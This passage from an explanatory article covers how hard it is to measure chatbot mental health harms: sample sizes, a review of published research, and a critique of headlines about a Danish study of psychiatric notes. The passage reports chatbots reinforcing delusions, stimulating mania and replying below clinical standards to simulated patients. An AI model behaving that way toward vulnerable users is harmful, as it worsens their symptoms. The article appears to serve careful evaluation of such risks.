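| 30 | 9.5% | 114,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best guess, so a model that passes 300 conversations may have a true failure rate far below 1%. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running the same ten prompts 30 times each would be much less informative than running 300 different prompts, and even a good sample of prompts can mislead if the test's format changes the model's answers.

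Anthropic's study shows that a small sample can easily miss a real problem. Someone who read 300 random Claude conversations would have about an 80% chance of finding none with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, even though 76,000 such conversations would occur each day at the scale the researchers imagined. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 3,900.

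Comparing two models takes far more conversations than testing one. Suppose an old model fails in 0.1% of conversations and a new one in 0.05%. In 1,000 conversations with each, the old model would fail once on average and the new one 0.5 times, so chance could easily make the new model look worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 conversations with each model. Transluce's comparison of old and new models used about 650 per model. That is plenty to show that a model stopped reinforcing delusions in most conversations, but too few to tell whether its rarest failures became half as common or twice as common.

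Researchers can find enough failures to count by choosing difficult conversations, as Transluce and OpenAI did. But measuring how often those failures occur in real use requires a very large random sample.

### What remains unmeasured

Diel and colleagues searched for all published research on mental health harms from chatbots like ChatGPT. In August 2026, they reported that 119 of the 3,137 articles they found were relevant.

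| Subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 36 |
| General discussion of possible harms, without new data | 32 |
| Use of chatbots for mental health support | 29 |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking and schoolwork | 15 |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 |

The number of articles on a subject reflects researchers' interest in it and how easy it is to study. A survey about emotional dependence takes a few weeks, while a study of psychosis needs patients. Psychosis is the harm that has worried the public most, but the seven articles on it are mainly conceptual.

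Most of the evidence doesn't show how often chatbots harm users. Studies that test chatbots with invented cases find that the replies often fall below clinical standards, but nobody acts on those replies. Surveys find more mental health symptoms among people who depend heavily on chatbots, but the symptoms could be causing the dependence. Diel and colleagues note that earlier reviews mostly covered chatbots designed as clinical tools, often used with professional supervision, while many of the severe cases involve people using general chatbots alone.

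The missing study would follow a large population for years and record both chatbot use and illness, as the case report on manic psychosis also recommends. It would also need to record which model people were using, but companies would replace every model in it several times during a three-year study. Nobody has yet measured injuries among users of an older and a newer model, so comparisons between the models rely on their replies in tests.

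### Five questions for one headline

In February 2026, the OECD added *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) to its database. The entry describes a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients as finding that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2026) reported that "increased use of chatbots may lead to worsening symptoms". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, whose research group at Aarhus University produced the study, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions.

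*What counts as harm?* Two researchers read patients' notes and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patients' symptoms. Their examples included a chatbot that stimulated mania, one that a patient used for compulsive checking, and one that was the subject of a delusion. This standard works for finding possible cases, but it is much weaker than proof of harm.

The team searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that 38 might have been harmed. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The true number could be much larger because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The number could also be smaller, since some of the 38 may not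 have been harmed.

Nobody knows how many chatbot users the 38 cases came from. Dividing 38 by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07%, but many of them may never have used a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned one gives 30%, but staff were probably more likely to write about chatbots when something had gone wrong. The 0.07% matches OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The study didn't measure how much anyone used chatbots, so it can't support Fortune's phrase about "increased use".

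*What is the base rate?* All the patients were receiving psychiatric care, and many would have got worse at times even without a chatbot. The study did not compare them with similar patients who had never used one. Possible harm appeared in the notes more often over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. More patients were probably using chatbots, too. So the increase is not evidence that newer models are worse for patients.

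The researchers say they don't know what would have happened without the chatbots. A patient who believed that ChatGPT was sending secret messages might have believed the same of a television ten years earlier. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their illness or feel less lonely, and some of them might have been worse off without one.

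According to the OECD entry, chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and even suicides, but Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. A more accurate headline would have been "Danish psychiatric notes describe possible chatbot harm in 38 patients". Østergaard still advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots. That advice is sensible even without a known rate of harm, because chatbots have also behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania.
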